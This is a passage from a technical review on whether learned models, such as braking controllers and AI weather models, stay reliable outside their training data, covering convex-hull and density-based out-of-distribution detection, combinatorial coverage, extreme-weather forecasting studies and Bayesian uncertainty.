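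Developers who train on a simulator can draw each variable independently across its range, so that some samples reach the corners of the box those ranges form. Recorded data are rarely spread this way. EASA allows one variable's range to depend on the values of others, which can exclude some corners, but a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 of them.

### The dispute over convex hulls

The convex hull leaves out empty corners, and many researchers use it to separate interpolation from extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition almost every prediction about an image is extrapolation. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above

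2^(d/2) / d,

and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and a point there is inside the hull only if the data surround it in every direction.

The amount of data needed for the hull to contain new points depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. That dimension can be high even if real images occupy a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data. When the points lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through all the surrounding dimensions, the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions. Adding surrounding dimensions made no difference when the points lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace.

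They then tested real images, which they cropped or shrank to between 1 and 147 dimensions. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet and picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
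|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Classifiers do well on these test sets, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull does little to predict how well a model will perform. A certificate limited to the hull would exclude nearly every image the system receives. Points outside the hull can also be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all test images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, lie outside the training hull, but their average distance from it is only 10% of its diameter.

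Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument of Balestriero and colleagues but thinks they tested for interpolation in the wrong space. Suppose two units in a network respond to one hidden quantity, each most strongly at a different value. As the quantity changes, the pair of responses traces a curve. A value halfway between two training values is inside their hull, but its pair of responses lies off the straight line joining the responses to those training values, and so outside the hull of those responses.

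Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, to recover the underlying space from the 128-unit last hidden layer of classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the autoencoder used eight numbers, and sometimes when it used four, the classifiers were as accurate on the reconstructed activity as on the original. Almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images in these small spaces, compared with about half when the autoencoder used 16 numbers.

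In the 16-number case, where the hull could be compared with distance, Bonnasse-Gahot fitted a regression that used hull membership and distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the classifier would label an image correctly. Distance contributed most, while the effect of hull membership was not reliable across networks and data sets. The classifier was wrong more often on images inside the hull but far from any training image, and it was usually right on images just outside the hull.

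Both sides agree that distance is the better guide, or at least that the hull is a poor one, but choosing the space in which to measure remains a problem. Balestriero and colleagues showed that eight standard compression methods make the corners of a high-dimensional cube appear to surround one another, although each corner is outside the hull of the rest. An autoencoder could do the same. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compression kept what the classifier uses, but the compression could still lose differences the classifier ignores, such as those between dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. A monitor may need those differences. The distance result also comes from ordinary test images, with no foreign ones included.

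Points inside the training data in input space can also fall outside it in a learned feature space. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) gives an example in which inputs that lie between training inputs have features outside the hull of the training features, and argues that these inputs should count as outside. A certificate that defines "inside" by features therefore has to specify the exact network and layer, and retraining the network changes which inputs count as inside.

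### Where density peaks and samples do not fall

A density threshold avoids the hull's problem with holes, but in high dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the point of highest density. If each sample consists of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its squared distance from the origin averages 1,000. Samples therefore lie near a radius of √1000, or about 31.6, and almost all are between 29.5 and 33.7. The density is highest at the origin, where it is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at radius 31.6. But the probability that a sample falls within 20 of the origin is below 1 in 10⁶⁸, because that region has so little volume compared with the shell where most samples lie.

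The generative models that some detectors use have shown this problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes the density exactly, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.39, where a lower value means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the density of a typical SVHN image was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models barely changed it. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

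A car's density-based monitor could fail to flag a camera covered by snow. The image would be almost uniform, and the monitor might rate it as more familiar than any road image in the training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they sit nearer the centre of the distribution. In the example with 1,000 numbers, data from another source with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lie near radius 15.8, where the density is about 10¹⁶³ times higher than at radius 31.6.

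The effect can occur even if the model is perfect. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work. For familiar data P, foreign data Q and a model M, the average log density of familiar data minus that of foreign data is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL(·‖M) measures how badly M fits the data. With a perfect model of the 1,000 numbers, KL(P‖M) is 0, KL(Q‖M) is 318, and H(Q) − H(P) is −693. The total is −375, so even a perfect model gives the foreign data a much higher log-likelihood on average.

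*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give foreign images high density and still never generate them. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can give them high density by concentrating a tiny probability in a very thin region. Suppose a three-dimensional model puts one sample in a million in a foreign cluster. The familiar cluster is one unit wide in two directions, the foreign cluster is one unit wide in one, and both are a ten-millionth of a unit thick in their remaining directions. The density is then ten times higher at the centre of the foreign cluster than at the centre of the familiar one. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image only if it has high density and the model also varies in many directions around it.

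Later work casts doubt on the variance explanation. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added faint noise to the house-number images. The images' pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but their density fell below that of the familiar photographs. Explanations based on entropy and the number of directions fit this result better, because even faint noise adds variation in directions where a smooth image had almost none.

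Neither explanation accounts for everything Lu and colleagues found. They ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network, and most rankings ran from simple to complex images. They also trained models on only the most complex image in the training set. One model, iGPT, still ranked the test images almost as it had after full training, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94. Glow reached at least 0.84, but PixelCNN++ only 0.13. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open. For at least two of the models, the density ranking depended very little on which images the model had seen, so the ranking is a poor way to define the region the model was trained on.

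### Typical sets and the choice of units

An obvious repair is to reject inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log density is within ε of the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For the 1,000 numbers, the typical set is a thin shell around radius 31.6. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, used this idea to build a test that compares the average negative log-density of a batch of inputs with the model's entropy. The test caught several image sets from outside the training data that a plain density threshold had missed, but its success on the same images varied greatly between models. *SCOPED* (2025) applies the idea to single inputs and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

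The typical set constrains an input's distance from the mean but not its direction. An input with one value of 31.6 and 999 zeros lies on the shell and passes the test, even though a value 31.6 standard deviations from the mean would practically never occur. The test also fails when all typical inputs from a different distribution are typical under the model too, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge.

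Density and typicality share a deeper fault, which is that both depend on the variable used to describe the inputs. Suppose the training roads have friction coefficients spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9. If the engineers record μ, every road has the same density. If they record 1/μ, which is proportional to the stopping distance, the slipperiest roads have the lowest density, and a threshold that keeps 95% of roads rejects those with μ below 0.425. If they record μ², the same threshold rejects those with μ above 0.875. The roads and the information are the same in all three cases. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a suitable change of variables can put the densities of any points in any chosen order. It can also make the density constant, which makes every input typical.

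They conclude that developers must state the assumptions behind their choice of variables. In a certificate, "the densest 95% of the training data" therefore has no meaning until someone names the variables and their units.

### Coverage of combinations

Software testers have long worked with named factors, and some now apply their methods to training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for comparing data sets by the combinations of factor values they contain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes how testers divide each factor into bands, choose a number t, and calculate the t-way coverage, which is the share of all valid combinations of bands from t factors that occur in the data. In the example with 1,000 stops, the data contain three of the four pairs of friction and speed bands, so the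 two-way coverage is 75%.

A second measure is the share of combinations seen in operation that were missing from the training data. Suppose that during a rainy week, cars brake on wet roads at both low and high speed, but the training data contains only one of these two combinations. The measure is then 0.5. Engineers can compute it without labels and without running the model. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes such methods for describing a model's operating envelope and noticing when the model is leaving it.

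Pairs are easier to cover because there are far fewer of them than full combinations. Six factors with ten bands each have a million full combinations but only 1,500 pairs, and a few hundred well-chosen stops could include every pair. Those stops would still cover less than 0.1% of the full combinations. If worn tyres are dangerous only at high speed on wet roads, the data could contain each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

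The result also depends on the bands. If the engineers split friction into five bands instead of two, coverage falls from 75% to 50% with no change in the data, and the damp road moves from inside to outside. A combination counts as covered after a single example, so coverage doesn't reflect how often each combination occurs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, studied how this frequency affects performance in a pilot with several classical learning algorithms. Uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it, and adding more data did not always help.

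For images, someone first has to identify the factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that divides an autoencoder's compressed space into regions of equal density and covers combinations of those regions. This avoids naming factors by hand, but the method then has the problems of learned spaces.

One way to report coverage is to count the dimensions that the training data leave unsampled, about which the model has no information. *Instability-Avoiding Active Learning for Cluster Expansions in Complex Multielement Materials* (2026) does this for arrangements of atoms, each described by a long list of numbers. The training data for the energy model left 95 dimensions unsampled, or 5.7% of the total, and a larger data set reduced this to 41. However, data can span every dimension and still be sparse almost everywhere, just as three points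 can span a plane without filling it.

### What a certificate could state

"The region the model was trained on" has a usable meaning when engineers can name a few variables, measure them in operation and count the training examples in each part of the region. For the 1,000 stops, a certificate could state:

- the variables, their units and the instruments that measure them: friction estimated from wheel slip, and speed in m/s;
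- the region: μ from 0.4 to 0.5 at 5 to 10 m/s, and μ from 0.7 to 0.9 at 5 to 15 m/s;
- the sampling density: in cells of 0.05 by 1 m/s, about 5 stops per cell on wet roads and 24 on dry ones.

The last line shows how little evidence supports the wet part of the region. Even if the network predicted all five stops in a wet cell correctly, its failure rate there could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. For a dry cell with 24 correct predictions out of 24, the limit is about 12%. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 from counts alone, the engineers would need about 30,000 stops in each of the 50 cells, or 1.5 million in total. They would need fewer if they assumed that errors change slowly between neighbouring cells, but they would have to justify that assumption, as they would the slope limit L.

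For a component that takes camera images, the certificate could name conditions that other instruments can measure, such as light, rain and the distance to an object. Developers could add a distance check in a specified feature space as a second filter, but no number of examples would show that it catches every relevant difference. The number of variables has to stay small. Six variables with ten intervals each make a million cells, and 30,000 stops per cell would come to 30 billion stops. Engineers would therefore need either an assumption that links the cells or evidence that most of the variables do not affect the prediction.

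## Whether leaving the training data makes the model wrong

A certificate limited to the training region excludes every prediction outside it, including the correct ones. If learned models usually extrapolate well, the limit excludes many correct predictions and adds little safety. But a guarantee needs the limit if the models fail outside the region without warning.

Weather forecasting offers unusually direct evidence because researchers can remove extreme weather from a model's training data and then compare its forecasts with extremes that really happened. An AI weather model is a learned world model. Its network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, then repeats this step to forecast days ahead. Most such models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Researchers can also compare the AI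 forecasts with those from physics-based models, which solve equations of motion that still apply to weather outside the historical record.

### A model trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. One version left out every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms.

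| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, none with strong storms | About as good |
| The 25% with strong tropical storms | Storms stop strengthening near the training limit |
| Those with strong storms in the Western Pacific | Many storms there reach Category 5 |
| Those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | Many storms there reach Category 5 |

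The random version shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. Each version was trained five times, from different random starting weights. The resulting networks were tested on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, which the study defines as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different initial states.

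Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical example. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full data predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, with its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. When a forecast began after a storm had passed the training limit, these networks predicted that it would weaken back towards the range in their training data.

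The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed the fault. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as those trained with them on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 storms. A check of physical consistency would not have revealed it either. Above the lowest layer of air in a real cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms.

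### Learning from other places

The networks that failed had still trained on many cyclones outside the tropics with very low pressures, below 988 hPa, so a monitor that checked only the global range of pressures would have accepted a Category 5 storm. These other cyclones get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Strong tropical storms in another ocean were more useful for training. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the Western Pacific, the networks trained without strong storms there performed about as well as those trained on everything.

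The April 2024 rain in Dubai is a second example. ERA5 shows 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts from three AI models. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks above 50 mm. FuXi's prediction stayed below 33 mm five days ahead but reached 44 mm one day ahead.

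Humidity and northward wind were both unusually high for Dubai. Each had reached such levels there before, but never together, so the local data contained no example of the combination. The training data did include many storms of the same type from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. The study calls learning from such storms "translocation" and reserves "extrapolation" for learning from weaker storms in the same place.

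To tell the two apart, Sun and colleagues continued training GraphCast on data in which they had capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms outside Dubai. They left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast then predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for the 2024 storm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly. Its global accuracy hardly changed over 72 test forecasts.

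This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data paired storms that should produce 60 mm of rain with a recorded 30 mm, so the network learned a wrong rule for such storms. A model that could extrapolate from weaker storms might have learned the same rule. The cyclone experiment tests extrapolation better because it removed the strong storms and left the remaining data correct.

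### Records and the way researchers score them

A record at one weather station may resemble weather that has occurred elsewhere, so tests on local records mix weather that resembles the training data with weather that doesn't. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test of this kind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the test defined local records of heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models predicted too few new records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the models' structure limits how well they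 can extrapolate.

Van Velthoven and colleagues object that a perfect forecaster would show the same pattern if it gave only an average. Suppose that, given today's weather, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best single forecast under squared error is 38 °C. About 16% of such days break the record, and their average temperature is about 41 °C, so the forecast is on average about 3 °C too low on those days. On days above 42 °C, it is on average nearly 5 °C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the day breaks the record, even though the forecast is based on the true distribution.

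*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the scoring matters. Zhongwei Zhang was also first author on the original test. The paper compares three AI models with the ECMWF model, using forecasts of one to ten days for land in 2022. The table shows how many records each model missed and how many of its predicted records did not happen.

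| Model | Heat records missed | False heat alarms | Wind records missed | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

The physics-based model generally had the smallest errors when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, but Aurora was generally best when they also counted false alarms. Neither score is neutral, because the first ignores false alarms and the second penalises them three times as heavily as misses of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in calibration.

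For a safety guarantee, the missed records matter more than the ranking. A model that misses 90% of wind records would be a poor monitor on a crane, even if it raised few false alarms. The forecasts are still informative, so engineers could treat any forecast close to the record as an alarm. They would have to use the few past records to decide how close a forecast must be.

Newer AI systems produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on new heat, cold and wind records in 2022. They used a score that also counts false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI systems' error scores were 18% to 34% lower than the ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, they were only 2% to 10% lower for heat and 9% to 17% lower for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but the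 fourth, a small version of GenCast, had an error score 29% higher than the ensemble's at two days.

For heat, WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based ensemble was even larger at temperatures far beyond the old records, but much of it came from days when no such temperature occurred. In its two-day forecasts, the physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 observations of such heat, some probably from the same heat wave. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored just these 28, WeatherNext 2 had an 18% larger error than the physics-based ensemble. Switching the reference data from ERA5 to ECMWF's operational analysis also reversed some of the temperature rankings.

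Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report a clearer result for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The AI ensembles they tested also missed fewer records than ECMWF's ensemble, and weather station measurements confirmed the advantage. Together with the results for cold, this makes it unlikely that AI weather models are generally unable to forecast beyond local records. It does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because any similar heat waves in other regions remained in the training data.

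### What the favourable cyclone results test

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. They compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with ECMWF's ensemble on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, and FGN and an operational version of GenCast on 53 storms from 2025. They scored each forecast by turning the predicted positions into a probability density and measuring that density where the storm actually went. They left out storms for which too few forecasts contained a matching cyclone.

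FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 remaining storms from 2025, and operational GenCast did so on 78%. In the earlier period, GenCast did so on 68% of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%. The models also reproduced the link between strong winds and low pressure, but FGN and operational GenCast underestimated peak winds.

This differs from the failure of the restricted FourCastNet networks for two reasons. First, the training data of these models included decades of strong cyclones, so most of the test storms were rare but not new. Second, the best results are for storm paths, which depend mainly on large-scale winds that occur all the time. The restricted networks also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well. A model can therefore be reliable outside its training data for one output and unreliable for another, so a certificate would have to specify which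 outputs it covers.

The weak winds may have little to do with extrapolation, since ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones trained a model on a cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's intensity forecasts beat those of specialised regional models, despite far coarser input. This suggests that better training data can correct much of the error.

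Rarity alone also predicts errors poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model on 104 cyclones in the Northwest Pacific. Pangu-Weather's position errors were on average 13.5% smaller than the ECMWF model's for the 83 cyclones with ordinary paths, but 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. For the seven that moved in loops, the rarest group, its errors were 32.9% smaller. Seven storms are too few to establish the size of that advantage, but the result does not fit the rule that rarer paths produce larger errors.

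### New labels and new inputs

The training data contained no storm like Dubai's at that location but did contain storms of the same type elsewhere. In tests of materials models, it can be similarly unclear whether a case is outside the training data. Researchers may leave all compounds of one metal out of the training data and call the test extrapolation, even though the data still include compounds of a chemically similar metal with nearly the same descriptors. A good score on such a test would show only that the model can interpolate.

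Schultz and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring how far each test item was from the remaining data. To support a claim of extrapolation, a developer would need to report this distance as well as the score. The car's stops in a new town do not test extrapolation if the town's roads have the same friction, slopes and speeds as those in the training data.

### When the structure fits the target

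As *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* showed, ReLU networks can extrapolate well if the target is a straight line. Engineers can sometimes make it one by changing the inputs and outputs. For the car, taking logarithms of the braking formula gives

ln(stopping distance) = ln(v²/2g) − ln μ,

which is a straight line with a slope of −1 at any fixed speed. Suppose a network learns this relation from stops on dry and wet roads, but with a slope of −0.98. On ice, it predicts about 112 m instead of 115 m. The original network, trained on data from the same roads, predicts 50 m.

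This improvement came from the engineers rather than the data. They had a physical reason to expect the logarithms to lie on a straight line, and they built that expectation into the model. A different architecture could undo the benefit. A network whose predictions drift towards a constant, as in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, would still predict too short a distance on ice. The cyclone forecasts that stalled near 980 hPa look somewhat similar, although they did not settle on a single value.

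Good forecasts alone do not show that a network has learned the physical mechanism. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. Their predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Physics-based models cannot do this, because small errors grow out of control when the models solve their equations backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the AI models' accuracy and their unphysical behaviour to training data that leave out small, fast processes.

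Developers can also use a learned model where its errors do less harm. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model. Used alone, the network misjudged how often heat waves occur, even those expected once every few decades. The researchers then ran 400 simulations with the climate model itself and used the network's forecasts to decide which ones to duplicate and which to stop. The climate model still computed all the weather, and the method adjusted the probabilities to account for the copying. Its estimates were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with up to about 100 times less computation than usual.

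A verifier could similarly use the learned component only to guide its search for accidents. The component's mistakes would then make the search slower or the estimate noisier, but would not bias the estimated probability. The guarantee would depend on whether the physics-based model matches the real world.

### Where the valid region lies

The valid region is the set of conditions in which the model's errors are small enough for the guarantee to hold. It can extend beyond the training region. GraphCast predicted more rain in Dubai than any storm in its training data had brought there, because the same mechanism had produced heavier rain elsewhere. The network trained on logarithms would predict the stopping distance on ice well, because the formula still holds there.

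A model can also be wrong inside the region its training data covers. GraphCast's training data included a storm outside the tropics with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues tested the model on the five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm. Five days ahead, it predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. They attribute part of this error to smoothing, which occurs because AI weather models learn large patterns more easily than small ones. A guarantee limited to the training range would still have covered all five storms.

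Engineers can test a proposed extension directly by withholding some of the data from training. They could train the braking network only on roads with μ of at least 0.5 and test it at 0.4. If it continued in a straight line, it would predict a stopping distance of 27.5 m, about 1.1 m too short, while the logarithmic network would be almost exactly right. With 50 test stops and 1 m of scatter, the average error would be uncertain by only about 0.14 m, so the engineers could easily tell which network follows the formula more closely.

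A withheld test supports using a model outside its training data only about as far as the gap the test covers. Going further requires a reason to believe that the same mechanism still applies. The 1.1 m test error fits within the 3.72 m safety margin, which could wrongly suggest that the original network is safe to use slightly outside its data. When the network is trained on all roads with friction down to 0.4 and used on ice at 0.1, its prediction is 65 m short.

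## Whether reported uncertainty rises where error rises

A prediction that is 65 m short would do less harm if the model reported an uncertainty of that size, because the verifier would then reject the controller on ice. The spread of the five braking networks' predictions on ice was only 4.2 m. This is still about 20 times the spread on familiar roads, so it may be good enough for some purposes.

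Engineers can use reported uncertainty as an alarm, as a bound on the error, or to rank inputs by risk, for example when choosing which roads to test next. Ranking depends only on the order of the uncertainties. If every uncertainty shrank to a tenth of its value, the ranking would stay the same, but the alarm would need a new threshold and the bound would be ten times too small.

### Exact inference with an unsuitable kernel

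Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks. With suitably scaled random weights, the output of such a network is a sum of infinitely many small contributions, which makes it a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. The usual formula then gives the posterior variance exactly, so developers can't blame poor warnings from these networks on approximations in computing the posterior.

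In regression models fitted to points from two clusters, uncertainty with the squared-exponential kernel was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty did not follow the clusters. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like infinitely wide ones, even at moderate widths.

In a longer paper, D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain the difference by writing the variance at a new input x as

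k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the factors βᵢ depend on x and the training inputs. For the squared-exponential kernel, the first term is the same everywhere. The second adds up bumps centred on the training inputs, much like a kernel density estimate. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the data.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the first term is

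k(x, x) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2)(σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/d),

where σ_w² and σ_b² set the prior variances of the weights and biases. It grows with distance from the origin, wherever the data are. The second term depends on the lengths of x and xᵢ and the angle between them, not simply on how far apart they are. Without biases, two inputs in the same direction from the origin have a correlation of 1 at any distance, so a measurement at one determines the value at the other.

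For the car, this leaves very little uncertainty on ice. A wide ReLU network with friction as its only input computes a line with many tiny random bends. If data from many stops fix the line's height and slope at μ = 0.4, only the bends between 0.1 and 0.4 can add uncertainty on ice, where μ = 0.1. With one hidden layer and equal prior variances for weights and biases, those bends contribute less than 1% of the prior variance. A prior standard deviation of 30 m on ice therefore shrinks to less than 3 m, even though no stop was on ice. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.1, most of the 30 m would remain.

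Developers can choose an architecture with a better kernel. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations, and networks built from radial basis functions, come close to the squared-exponential kernel and, like it, give higher uncertainty where training data are sparse. Their demonstrations use only a few input dimensions, and they warn that the link between uncertainty and data density probably gets much weaker as dimensions are added.

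They also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images of two digits at a time. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely. Comparing only these extremes does not show how much the groups overlap.

### Prior knowledge that removes the warning

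Low uncertainty far from the data can be justified. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule one out, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. A braking model that assumes stopping distance equals c/μ, with c unknown, can learn c from dry roads and then predict stopping distances on ice with low uncertainty. Those predictions are right because the assumption is right, but the model's uncertainty would be just as low if the assumption were wrong.

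This creates a conflict between accurate prediction and warning. In one example, the data came from a function with a known repeating pattern. A kernel that assumed repetition had about half the squared error of the squared-exponential kernel on withheld data (0.014 compared with 0.029), though both figures varied widely. It also made the training data more probable, a common criterion for choosing a kernel. But its uncertainty did not show where the data were, so a developer who chose the kernel by either measure would have lost the warning.

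Some methods take a developer's description of how predictions should vary and find a prior over the model's weights that produces this behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. To get high uncertainty on ice, the engineers would have to include icy roads in that set, so they would again be declaring a region in advance.

### Pixels that were always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares a Bayesian network sampled using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to the same architecture after ordinary training. The Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but on the most heavily pixelated version, it was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinarily trained network. The paper identifies weights that the training data leave undetermined as a cause of the Bayesian network's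 lower accuracy on the altered photographs.

Suppose a pixel near the edge of the image is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel are always multiplied by 0, so they have no effect on how well the network fits. If the weights are independent under the prior, Bayes' rule leaves the distribution of these weights unchanged, and every sampled network has random values for them. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero instead.

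Suppose a unit receives a total input of 2 from the rest of the image and has 100 such weights, each with a standard normal prior. If a corrupted image sets the 100 pixels to 1, they add a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 to the input. In about 42% of the sampled networks, the total is negative and the unit outputs 0. In many of the others, the output is far too high. Averaging over networks does not cancel the noise, because the ReLU removes only the negative values, so the unit's average output rises from 2 to about 5.1.

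The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation, such as two pixels whose values always add up to 1. The combination of weights that responds to violations of the equation keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian network's accuracy fell, while the ordinary network's hardly changed. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. Noise is more likely than rotation or shearing to break such equations, which also explains why it hurt Bayesian networks more.

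As a remedy, they propose giving the first-layer weights the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so every sampled network has a weight close to zero. This improved accuracy under most shifts and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. It did not solve the problem entirely. On photographs with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than ordinary training, and a convolutional network for digits needed a further change to its prior. The computing cost also limited the experiments to small networks.

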